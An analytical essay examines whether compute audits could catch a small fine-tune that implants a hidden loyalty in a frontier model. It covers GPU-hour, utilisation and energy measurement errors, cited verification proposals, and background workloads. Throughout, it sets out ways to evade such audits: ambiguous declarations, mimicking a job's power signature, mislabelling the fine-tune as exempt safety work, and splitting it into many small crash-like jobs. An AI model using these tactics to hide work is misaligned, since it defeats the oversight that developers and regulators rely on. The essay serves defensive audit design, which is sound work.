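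They point out that a power reading may therefore fit more than one amount of compute, such as one number of FLOP if the chip was training and another if it was answering prompts. A dishonest developer can exploit this ambiguity. Suppose one server could have done either 100 units of training or 200 of inference (running a finished model), while a second could have done either 200 of training or 100 of inference. The developer declares the 100-unit option on each server but actually does the 200-unit option on each. The declaration matches the power readings and leaves 200 units of work hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting declarations that assign work to machines poorly suited to it, since an honest developer has no reason to be that wasteful.

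Option B works best for inference, where there is normally nothing to recompute and HFU equals MFU. It combines poorly with Option A for training. Under the strictest version of Option B, the auditor assumes no recomputation, but developers often need recomputation to train at the speed assumed under Option A.

### Option C: matching physical signatures

Option C goes back to counting chip-hours, but the auditor accepts an hour only if the chip behaved as its declared job predicts:

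chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose signature matches a verified declared job

The signature might be the pattern of power draw over time, or of data moving in and out. For example, a register might assign 1,000 chips to a training run for 24 hours. Power draw on 990 of them matches the pattern expected for that run, but the other ten show a different pattern all day. The auditor accepts 23,760 chip-hours and knows which ten chips to ask about for the remaining 240. Under Option A, those 240 chip-hours are 1% of the run, so a slightly wrong MFU would hide them.

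Here the auditor has to trust the predicted signature. The auditor can predict it by running the declared job on similar chips it controls, though a backdoor in those chips could falsify the test. It can also calculate the signature from a model of the workload. An attacker might finish a declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal signature, and use the time saved for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues leave open whether that is practical.

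Option C can back up the others. If a developer finds a way to train faster than the auditor assumed and hides it to gain spare hours under Option A, the faster method may change the signature.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an alternative that doesn't rely on outside measurements. A secure processor attached to each chip would record how much compute went into each intermediate result and pass this on with the result as a "receipt". Anyone tracing the receipts back to the random starting weights could add up the FLOP behind a finished model. The receipts could also carry fingerprints of the training data. This is appealing for detecting hidden loyalties because a separate fine-tune would appear in the history of the model that customers use, however little of the cluster's compute it took. But the scheme needs trusted hardware beside the chips, and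 Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to require redesigned equipment.

### Missed jobs and false alarms

In Options A and B, the auditor has to choose between letting some undeclared compute through and suspecting honest developers. In the Option A example, the auditor assumed an MFU of 50%. If the auditor had assumed 40% and the developer had actually reached 50%, the auditor would have credited the declared run with 6.9 million chip-hours when it used 5.6 million. The developer, or an insider who knew about the difference, could then have used 1.4 million undeclared chip-hours without creating a discrepancy in the balance.

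Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high MFU in Option A and a low ratio of HFU to MFU in Option B, which leaves little room for cheating. But an honest developer whose run had problems, or whose software is mediocre, won't reach the assumed efficiency and won't be able to account for all of its compute.

They suggest setting the MFU at the best level achievable in practice, instead of a large overestimate, and giving slower developers technical help to reach it. For Option B, a developer could agree to keep its recomputation below a fixed ratio, though banning recomputation altogether would make training considerably less efficient. These remedies make sense for a treaty between states, but a company seems less likely to slow its training or accept outside engineers so that an auditor can look for a 450-hour job.

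Baker and colleagues propose responding to an unexplained remainder by first asking for clarification, then sampling more heavily in the suspicious cluster, and only later demanding more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. For a frontier developer, the first step might be enough to explain most remainders, since somebody usually knows why a cluster ran slowly. But an auditor can only ask about a remainder that stands out from the usual ones.

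### Why the auditor has to verify the declared jobs

Declared use in the balance has to be verified because a developer, or an insider with access to the register, can close any gap by overstating how much compute a run used. If the register lists 10,000 GPU-hours for a run that took 9,550, the extra 450 hide the example job.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to inflate a declaration. Someone could claim to have run the same job more often than they did, or submit code containing calculations the chips never carried out. They could also declare inference whose answers are predictable without running the model. Auditors can look for duplicates, inspect the code for pointless work and demand the intermediate results as well as the answers. Baker and colleagues think the code inspection is the hardest of these checks.

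The main defence against fabricated records is re-execution, which means rerunning randomly chosen parts of a declared job to see whether the results match. Comparing declared and total use also helps, because a developer with little unaccounted compute has little available for fabricating a convincing record.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calculates that re-running 3,200 randomly chosen inference sequences gives a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified 0.1% of its records. The example job uses about two millionths of the example cluster's GPU-hours. If the developer hid it behind false inference records making up that share of the total, the same sample would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

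A less demanding check compares several estimates of the same run's compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends this check for enforcing the EU's AI Act. The study was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. One estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and the utilisation. Another uses the number of parameters and tokens, as in the formula for the example job. A third could come from energy use.

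Erben and colleagues would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider broke the rules. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this test is far too coarse to find a small job. It also relies on the developer's own numbers, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect fraudulent reporting. Records from a cloud company are more independent if the developer doesn't own the cloud.

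### What belongs on the declared side

Laws like the AI Act give developers an incentive to report as little compute as possible, which has led to debate about what they should count. The answers matter when comparing declared and total use because a developer may well give an auditor the figures it already prepared for a regulator.

Erben and colleagues want to count compute that directly contributes to the parameters of the final model, and to leave out discarded experimental branches. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count them. They propose seven principles:

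1. Count all the compute and money that a project spends on developing a model, including recomputation, discarded branches and the preparation of data.
2. Exclude the cost of open models and datasets that the developer got for free.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where nobody has exact figures.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
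6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the standards regularly.

The first principle is a response to guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommended leaving recomputation and discarded branches out of the count. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers keep large parts of their work from regulators. In a comparison of declared and total use, leaving out a failed experiment would also make it look like undeclared compute, because it used the chips whether or not the law counts it.

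The fifth principle also helps auditors, who can check an itemised list of jobs against scheduler logs and bills but could not check a single total.

The third principle would cause problems for a balance. Casper and colleagues want to avoid punishing developers for safety work, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Such training is often a small fine-tune near the end of development, like the example job, so an attacker could label the loyalty as safety work and claim the exemption. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can examine, which helps if the auditor does so. A developer could also exempt the compute from the legal threshold but still list the job, so that the balance includes it.

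Even their broad definition covers only model development. A balance for a whole cluster must also include the compute used to serve customers.

Casper and colleagues also note that models that differ only by a little fine-tuning often, but not always, behave alike. Because regulating each one separately may be impractical, they suggest that policymakers might regulate families of models instead. An attacker who fine-tunes a copy of an audited model creates another model in the same family. Rules that treat a family as one model would reduce paperwork, but they would also give an auditor less reason to ask how the copy differs from the original.

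### Finding undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues discuss undeclared runs separately, and their first step is to identify organisations with enough compute to train a large model. Cloud companies could identify their biggest customers, much as banks identify clients to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters using public announcements, mandatory disclosures and chipmakers' sales records, possibly supplemented by satellite images. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so much of this would depend on other countries.

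These measures might expose a company that trained a frontier model in secret, but they would not expose a secret fine-tune at a company that regulators already know about. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. A fine-tune that implants a loyalty doesn't need to raise any score, and an attacker would prefer that it didn't. Of the measures Erben and colleagues discuss, whistleblower protection seems the most relevant to a hidden loyalty, at least if the attacker has human accomplices.

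### The scale the method was meant for

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, and they suggest the threshold could be higher in practice. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days provide 2.9 million chip-hours, enough for about 6,400 of the example jobs. Shavit likewise says his framework doesn't apply to small-scale training, and acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing model can cause substantial harm.

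The proposals focus on large-scale computing because frontier training carries unusual risks and needs industrial quantities of hardware, so a regulator can concentrate on a few large organisations. A much lower threshold would affect ordinary people. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming chips have about the same computing power as 33 data-centre chips, so a rule covering tens of AI chips would also have to cover roomfuls of gaming PCs. Shavit considers it ethically unacceptable to police what people do on their own computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that leaving smaller-scale computing unmonitored could even be a benefit, because it limits government reach, but they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at large scale.

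Most of this doesn't apply to the search for a hidden loyalty. The fine-tune runs in a frontier developer's data centre, which these schemes already cover, so looking for smaller jobs there doesn't involve monitoring personal computers. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle when the suspect is a rogue employee or an AI agent, because the developer can do the accounting itself, with full access to its own code and logs, and doesn't need the secure facilities that rival states would want. If the suspect is an executive, an outsider has to do the accounting, and confidentiality becomes a problem again.

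The remaining reason, limited precision, applies in full. Baker and colleagues note that verification usually relies on random samples and approximations, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They doubt that power meters and similar sensors would catch even small deployments of a frontier model, because such deployments could fall within the margin of error. Security features inside the chips, or taps on the network between them, might do better because they can show which code and data the chips handled.

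## How precisely GPU-hours, utilisation and energy can be measured

The margin of error that concerns Baker and colleagues depends on what the auditor measures. Scheduler logs can give GPU-hours almost exactly, and good meters measure electricity use to within about 1%. Utilisation is much less certain, but an auditor needs it, or something equivalent, to convert GPU-hours or energy into FLOP.

An error's effect also depends on whether it is random or systematic. Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so most of them cancel when an auditor adds up many readings. If each of 100,000 chips has a power sensor with its own independent error of about 3%, the total is off by only about 0.01%, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of chips. Systematic errors shift every reading in the same direction. If all the sensors read 1% high, the total is 1%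 too high however many chips there are. A constant systematic error does less harm when the auditor compares one month with the next, since it affects both equally.

### GPU-hours

If the start and end times in the scheduler log are accurate to a second, the length of a 45-hour job is known to within about a thousandth of one per cent. The total GPU-hours available are the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period in hours. Neither figure involves much measurement, so serious errors usually come from missing or false records.

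Hardware failures add some uncertainty to GPU-hour counts. Erben and colleagues report that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 4,300 times in 90 days. If each failure took an eight-chip server out of service for a day, the cluster would lose about 830,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of its total. An auditor can subtract those hours if the developer logs its repairs. Otherwise, the auditor can't distinguish them from hours that somebody used and didn't record.

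Because of these failures, Erben and colleagues think logs for every GPU would be unwieldy and suggest that regulators accept averages for a whole run. That is reasonable for checking a legal threshold, but an auditor looking for small jobs needs the itemised log. On the example cluster, rounding the average participation rate to the nearest 0.1% could put the total off by 108,000 GPU-hours, enough for 240 of the example jobs.

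When two jobs share a chip for an hour, they use one GPU-hour between them, and Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure how much of the chip each job used. They expect sharing to be rare in frontier training, where the model normally fills the chip's memory, but a small fine-tune could share a chip more easily.

If the auditor doesn't trust the scheduler, the chips could record GPU-hours instead. Baker and colleagues describe security software on the chips that would issue a signed certificate for each workload, stating the GPU-hours it took. The auditor would already know the total GPU-hours from the number of chips, so if the developer withheld a certificate, some hours would be unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues add that such a system would have to guard against overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed), because an overclocked chip does more work per hour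 than the auditor would expect.

Even a perfect log doesn't show how much work a chip did in each hour, which depends on its utilisation.

### Utilisation

"Utilisation" can refer to two different measurements, and the one that is easier to obtain is less useful. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is the share of time the chip was running any program at all. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the useful arithmetic the chip performed as a share of the most it could have performed in that time. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from its own memory can have high GPU utilisation and very low MFU.

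Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured MFU and GPU utilisation in almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU. They varied the batch size, which is the number of text sequences the chip processes at once. MFU was between 0.3% and 1.2% with one sequence, depending on the chip, and between 15% and 44% with 128. GPU utilisation on the Nvidia chips started at around 40% to 55% and levelled off near 90% as the batch size grew. On the one AMD chip it was 100% in every run, regardless of how much work the chip was doing.

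No sensor measures MFU. Someone has to calculate it:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP per second

For the example job, each token takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP. A chip that processes 50 tokens per second does 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 30% of a peak of 10^15. Each of the three inputs can be wrong:

- **Tokens per second** come from the developer's training logs. The number is easy to record accurately, but an auditor has to trust whoever kept the log or re-execute part of the run.
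- **FLOP per token** come from the model's design. The formula of 6 operations per parameter leaves out some arithmetic, so it tends to be low. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.
- **Peak speed** comes from the chip's datasheet, but it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles it. An auditor who assumes the wrong format can therefore be off by a factor of two.

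All of these errors are systematic within a run. The chips all train the same model with the same software, so an error in measuring one chip is repeated across thousands, and it doesn't average out as the run gets longer.

The error grows if the auditor has no training logs and must assume a typical MFU. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which leaves a threefold uncertainty in the compute. The uncertainty is wider if the auditor doesn't know what kind of work the chips did, since Baker and colleagues' range for all workloads is from below 1% to around 90%. Some causes of low utilisation are better understood, such as hardware failures. These interrupted Llama 3's training about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they lowered MFU by only about 1%.

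People outside a company often have to guess how many chips a run used, for how long, and at what utilisation. An auditor with the scheduler log knows the first two and has to estimate only the utilisation.

### Energy

Electricity use can be measured at several points between the chip and the grid. The most convenient instrument is the sensor on the GPU board, which software can read at any time. It calculates the current from the voltage across a small resistor. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour studied these sensors on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared about 20 of them with an external meter.

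The sensor was usually within 5% of the meter. Nvidia's documentation listed an error of 5 watts, but on a 700-watt chip a 5% error is 35 watts. Each card's sensor read too high or too low by nearly the same proportion at every power level, probably because its resistor differed slightly from the specification. Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern by model or manufacturer. This suggests that the errors are random from card to card and would largely cancel across a big cluster, although the researchers warn that this isn't guaranteed.

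The sample of 20 cards is too small to rule out a shared bias. With a typical error of 3%, the average is uncertain by more than half a per cent, so all the sensors could read that much too high without anyone noticing. The external meter could also be off by almost 3% at 300 watts, according to its specifications, so some of the disagreement may come from the meter.

The sensors also miss part of the power draw on the A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre chips, because the instantaneous reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues ran a test program that switched between high and low power in a 100-millisecond cycle. The energy error varied with the part of the cycle the sensor caught, and its standard deviation reached 30%. Adding short delays, so that the sensor caught different parts, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%. Most of this error should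 average out over a long job with an irregular rhythm, but a job that repeats at the sensor's own interval could produce a lasting bias.

A sensor in the server's power supply measures the energy used by everything in the box, which helps with the total but makes it harder to tell which job used the energy. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports two comparisons. On a server that several users shared, the power-supply reading was about 11 times the energy of the job under study. On a server reserved for one job, the power supply measured 210.9 kilojoules and the GPU's sensor 54.5. Seven idle GPUs, the main processor and the fans used most of the difference. Subtracting the server's idle power brought the readings closer, with an increase of 349 watts at the supply and 270 at the GPU. The job used the remaining 80 watts or so outside the GPU.

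Estimating a server's total energy use from GPU readings works well in some settings and badly in others. For steady training runs on one GPU, Enskat and Wiesner compared readings from two kinds of GPU with an external meter and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with a constant amount added for the rest of the machine. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) predicted the total from GPU readings for models answering prompts on several GPUs at once, with an average error between 28% and 44%. A developer's cluster does both kinds of work, so an auditor shouldn't assume that one ratio fits all of it.

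Dedicated meters are much more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated laboratory meter on a server with four H100s. The meter's stated accuracy is 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range, which at the study's settings comes to roughly 0.2% for a server drawing four kilowatts. Such an instrument would be impractical to install on every server in a data centre, but makers of metered power strips for racks commonly quote an accuracy of about 1%.

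Utilities bill large customers using revenue-grade meters, for which the American standard, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes of 0.2% and 0.5%. Large sites also need transformers to scale the current down before it reaches the meter, and these can add an error of similar size. A developer has little opportunity to alter a utility's readings, so they are a useful check on the developer's internal records. But a site usually has only a few such meters, so their errors don't cancel as the errors of 100,000 chip sensors might, and the readings include energy used by cooling, storage and lighting.

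### From energy to operations

An accurate energy reading still has to be converted into FLOP, and this is where most of the precision disappears. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, built a model of where the energy goes. It comes down to:

energy = sum of (amount of each activity × energy per unit) + idle power × time

The activities include arithmetic, reading and writing memory, and sending data between chips, and the energy used per operation or byte varies widely. On an A100, an operation takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the part of the chip built for matrix multiplication, which does most of the arithmetic in training, and about 13 picojoules in the general-purpose part. Moving a byte to or from the chip's main memory takes about 105 picojoules.

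Jobs that do the same number of FLOP can use different amounts of energy, depending on how much data they move to and from main memory. Suppose a job does 10^15 FLOP of matrix operations, which takes 700 joules. If it moves one byte for every 1,000 FLOP, the memory traffic adds 105 joules. If it moves one byte for every 100, the traffic adds 1,050 joules, and the job uses more than twice as much energy in total. Karfakis and colleagues measured runs whose durations matched to within 10% but whose energy per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

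Numbers with fewer bits need simpler circuits and less data movement, so an 8-bit operation takes less energy than a 16-bit one. An auditor who knows a job's energy use but not its number format can't tell whether it did many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones.

A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a faster clock speed, and the energy for each operation rises with the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage by 5% saves nearly 10% of this energy, but the slower clock makes the job take longer, so the chip uses more idle energy. Karfakis and colleagues fixed the clock speed in their single-GPU tests to keep such changes from affecting the results, but a developer running a real cluster might not fix it.

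**Temperature.** Hot chips leak more current, and they may also slow down to stay within their limits. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the speed of its largest training run varied by 1% to 2% over the day, and attributes this to midday heat affecting the chips' voltage and clock speed. Calibrating over whole days mostly cancels this variation, but an auditor who calibrates only at night will slightly overestimate how much work the chips do in the afternoon.

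Much of this error disappears if the auditor knows what the job was. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the energy of training runs on two to eight GPUs with an average error of 3.0%, and the error for answering prompts on several GPUs was 6.8%. They used published energy costs for the chip's components and made no adjustments to fit the results, but they knew the model, the batch size, the software and how the work was divided among the chips. An auditor can get those details from the register and verify them if the job is declared, but nobody supplies them for an undeclared job.

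When Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from MFU with one straight line for each kind of GPU, the average error was around 10%. With a separate line for each combination of GPU, precision and batch size, it fell to around 1%, close to the variation between repeats of the same run. That 1% is somewhat optimistic, since they measured it on the runs they had used to fit the lines.

An auditor using energy has to infer work from power, which magnifies errors because much of a chip's power goes on things other than arithmetic. Raising the batch size from 1 to 128 on the A100 increased MFU about seventyfold, from 0.4% to 28%, but increased power only from 189 to 307 watts, or just over 4 watts per percentage point of MFU. A sensor that reads 5% too high at 300 watts is off by 15 watts, equivalent to more than three points of MFU. At an MFU of 28%, the auditor would then overestimate the compute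 by about 12%.

### Estimating FLOP without seeing the code

A researcher tested this more difficult case in 2026 on two Nvidia V100 chips, a generation once common in frontier training. The estimator used only power, how busy the chips' memory was, and the traffic between the chips, with no access to the code. The researcher ran 88 configurations of a small language-model training job ten times each, then fitted the estimator to two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

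The first version, a simple formula, had a median error of 15.1%. Leaving out the memory and traffic readings reduced the error to 12.9%, so those readings seem to have added more noise than information. A small neural network that used all three signals reached 10.4%, but its median error rose to about 25% when an operator tried to mislead it.

The median error was 10.4%, so half of the configurations had larger errors. Much of the error probably comes from the characteristics of each job, such as the differences in memory traffic that Karfakis and colleagues reported. If so, measuring the same job for longer won't help, although errors on many different jobs might partly cancel. The researcher tested two older chips, whereas a frontier cluster has newer hardware, which might be easier or harder to model, and does many kinds of work that the tests didn't cover. The result against a hostile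 operator is less encouraging, because deliberate errors can't be expected to cancel.

### What official estimates count

Regulators mostly need to know whether a model's training compute is above a threshold, so they can accept much larger errors than someone looking for one small fine-tuning job. Erben and colleagues note that both ways of estimating training compute are approximations, affected by details such as drivers and how software is compiled, and recommend that any rules allow a margin of error.

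Differences in what is counted as training compute can change the total more than instrument error does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what providers should count under the AI Act. For the most capable models, this is compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute used to generate all 100.

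Providers may leave out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They may also leave out compute that helps only through what people learn from it. As with discarded experiments, these omissions would make declared use systematically too low if an auditor used the official figure in a balance.

The rules on modified models are even less suited to finding a hidden loyalty. Under the AI Act, a company that changes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 70,000 times the compute of the example job. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and they are meant to spare companies paperwork when adapting a model for ordinary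 purposes. But a developer that tracked only legally significant modifications would have no record of a fine-tune as small as the example job.

### Error sources compared

| Quantity | Source of error | Size | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Start and end times in the log | About 0.001% of a 45-hour job | Random |
| GPU-hours | Unlogged hardware failures | 0.4%, if each idles eight chips for a day | Systematic: the available total is too high |
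| GPU-hours | Averages rounded to 0.1% | Up to 0.05% | Fixed for the reporting period |
| Utilisation | MFU assumed from typical training runs | Threefold range (20% to 60%) | Systematic within a run |
| Utilisation | Wrong number format | Twofold | Systematic |
| Utilisation | Simple formula for FLOP per token | About 6% for Llama 3.1 405B | Systematic: too low |
| Energy | Calibration of chip sensors | Usually within 5% | Fixed for each chip, mostly random between chips |
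| Energy | Gaps in chip sensors' sampling | Up to 30% in a worst-case test | Mostly random, smaller over long irregular jobs |
| Energy | Whole server's energy attributed to one job | 3.9 to 11 times too high | Systematic |
| Energy | Server total predicted from GPU readings | 28% to 44% when answering prompts on several GPUs | Depends on the workload |
| Energy | Rack meter | About 1% | Mostly systematic for each meter |
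| Energy | Revenue-grade meter | 0.2% to 0.5%, plus transformers | Mostly systematic |
| Energy to FLOP | Workload known in detail | About 3% to 7% | Depends on the workload |
| Energy to FLOP | Workload unknown, honest operator | 10.4% median | Probably systematic for each kind of job |
| Energy to FLOP | Workload unknown, misleading operator | About 25% median | Systematic and deliberate |
| Work per hour | Daily temperature cycle | 1% to 2% | Cyclical, cancels over whole days |

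## Evaluations, failed runs and ablations as background

Even with perfect instruments, an auditor would have to tell the example job apart from a developer's honest small jobs, some of which use the same code, the same starting model and about as many GPU-hours.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs made up 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Without one video model, the MiniMax estimate falls to about 12%.

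These figures are shares of spending. Developers that rent chips pay by the GPU-hour, so the figures are a reasonable guide to GPU-hours. They are a worse guide to FLOP if, as Denain and Wu expect, experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

The rest of the money goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which test a training recipe before the developer commits to it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential before a long and costly pre-training run.

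Developers also use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. For Anthropic that year, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion of R&D compute and $2.7 billion of inference compute, based on press reports.

If the example cluster followed OpenAI's pattern, half of its 216 million GPU-hours would go to R&D, and a tenth of that half to final runs. This leaves 97 million GPU-hours for other research, 216,000 times what the example job uses. OpenAI's real number is probably higher, because its chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly 17 example clusters.

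The mix can also change within a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what happened after the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand, and that about 13% of the total moved to other models. An auditor who watched only the total would have seen it fall by about 2%.

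### Which jobs look like a loyalty fine-tune

An ablation is a run that leaves out one component to see what difference it makes. For example, to test whether the coding examples in its fine-tuning data also improve a model's maths, a team might fine-tune one copy on all the data and another on everything except those examples. Both runs would start from the developer's own weights and use its standard fine-tuning code on tens of thousands of conversations. A fine-tune that implants a hidden loyalty could use the same script with a different data file.

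Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the step size, which controls how far the weights move after each batch. A team that tries five step sizes at each of four LoRA ranks runs 20 nearly identical jobs. If an attacker with access to the project adds a loyalty fine-tune, the scheduler log lists 21 jobs.

Other kinds of work resemble the example job less closely:

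| Work | Compute compared with the example job | Does it change a model's weights? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of a fine-tuning recipe | Similar for each run | Yes | Same |
| Hyperparameter search | Similar for each run, but often many runs | Yes | Same |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually much larger at the frontier | Yes | Partly different, because the model also writes answers |
| Data generation | Similar for 60,000 conversations | No | Inference |
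| Evaluation | Often smaller | No | Inference |
| Failed or debugging run | Anything from minutes on one chip to days on thousands | Sometimes | Same as the run it was meant to be |
| Idle reservation | Any | No | None |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a grader scores them. Training makes the better attempts more likely. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, and a lower MFU for reinforcement learning. The example job's 30% would therefore be unusually high for a job labelled as reinforcement learning.

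Data generation can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. Developers may also generate millions of answers to train reward models. An attacker could hide the generation of data for implanting a loyalty in such work, but the fine-tuning itself would still look like training.

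A normal update to a released model uses much more compute than the example job. Epoch's low estimates are 10^25 FLOP for the original GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 1% of that for its updates. Even that 1% would be 10^23 FLOP, or about 200 example jobs. The example job is more like one of the trials that precede an update.

### Failures and job sizes

Large training runs stop often. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, pre-training on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. Meta attributes about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and about 13% to software bugs. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for example to update firmware.

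Meta says that the run was training effectively for more than 90% of the time. The chips provided about 21 million GPU-hours in those 54 days, so up to 2 million could have been lost, or 4,700 example jobs. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that interruptions reduced MFU by only about 1%, which would still mean some 470 example jobs. After a crash, the developer reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. The repeated work uses GPU-hours but produces nothing new, so even an honestly kept register will understate the GPU-hours used if it lists only the finished run.

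Some operators have published job traces, which are logs of every job on a cluster. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon et al., 2019) covers an early trace from Microsoft, with about 96,000 jobs from late 2017, before large language models. About 30% of the jobs failed or were cancelled by users, and these used more than half of the GPU time.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyses a later trace of language-model development at Shanghai AI Laboratory, covering March to August 2023. The median job lasted two minutes. On one of the laboratory's two clusters, evaluations made up more than 90% of the jobs but used 0.8% of the compute, while pre-training made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94%. These figures are consistent with Epoch's estimates, because the pre-training category would include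 runs that never led to a released model. About 40% of jobs failed. Users cancelled only about 7%, but the cancelled jobs used more than 60% of the GPU time, presumably because people often stop long training runs by hand.

The trace is three years old and comes from a cluster of a few thousand chips, and AI agents now start many jobs that people used to start. But if most jobs still last a few minutes, a 45-hour job would stand out, and an auditor could skip most of the log by checking only jobs above, say, 100 GPU-hours. An attacker can avoid this check by saving a checkpoint every half hour and running the fine-tune as 90 separate jobs of five GPU-hours each. To an auditor, these jobs would look much like a run that keeps crashing and resuming from its last checkpoint.

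### What the example job costs

Epoch AI puts the typical price of an H100 at about $2 an hour. At that price, the example job costs $900. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May, which would raise the job's cost to about $1,200.

In a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November, OpenAI estimated that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI services a day in October at list prices. The example job costs about as much as that researcher's agents use in three or four hours of an eight-hour day.

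List prices include the company's margin, so the chip time costs less than $2,400. Anthropic had a gross margin of about 40% in 2025. If the same margin applied to OpenAI's list prices, the researcher's daily use would cost about $1,440 to provide. That would pay for about 550 GPU-hours at the higher rental price, still more than the example job.

The figure is also growing quickly. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that recent growth was fast enough for a fourfold rise between August and October. A spending baseline from one quarter would therefore be out of date by the next.

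The comparison is limited because the $2,400 pays for inference, which looks quite different on a chip from a fine-tune. But it does show that a budget limit won't stop an attacker. Even the larger project estimated earlier, with its trials and audits, takes about 5,000 GPU-hours and costs $10,000 to $13,000. That equals four to six days of the median researcher's AI use, so a manager who approves spending at that level has no financial reason to question the project.

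### Unaccounted and mislabelled compute

A job that nobody declares adds to unaccounted compute. A developer can nearly eliminate this category by setting its scheduler to refuse any job without an owner and a stated purpose, and by recording idle chips separately. An attacker then has to give the loyalty fine-tune a false description, which makes it mislabelled compute. Subtracting declared use from total use no longer reveals it, so the auditor has to check whether each label is true.

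This is still an improvement, because someone who ran an undeclared job can say they forgot to register it, while a false label is a specific lie with a date and usually a name attached. The auditor can also test the label.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a detailed version of such a register. To verify that companies slow down their work on AI capabilities, they would check how much compute goes to that work and how much to customers or safety. For each R&D workload, the company would log the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the GPU-hours, the code and the datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent and point to any further jobs or agents the job started.

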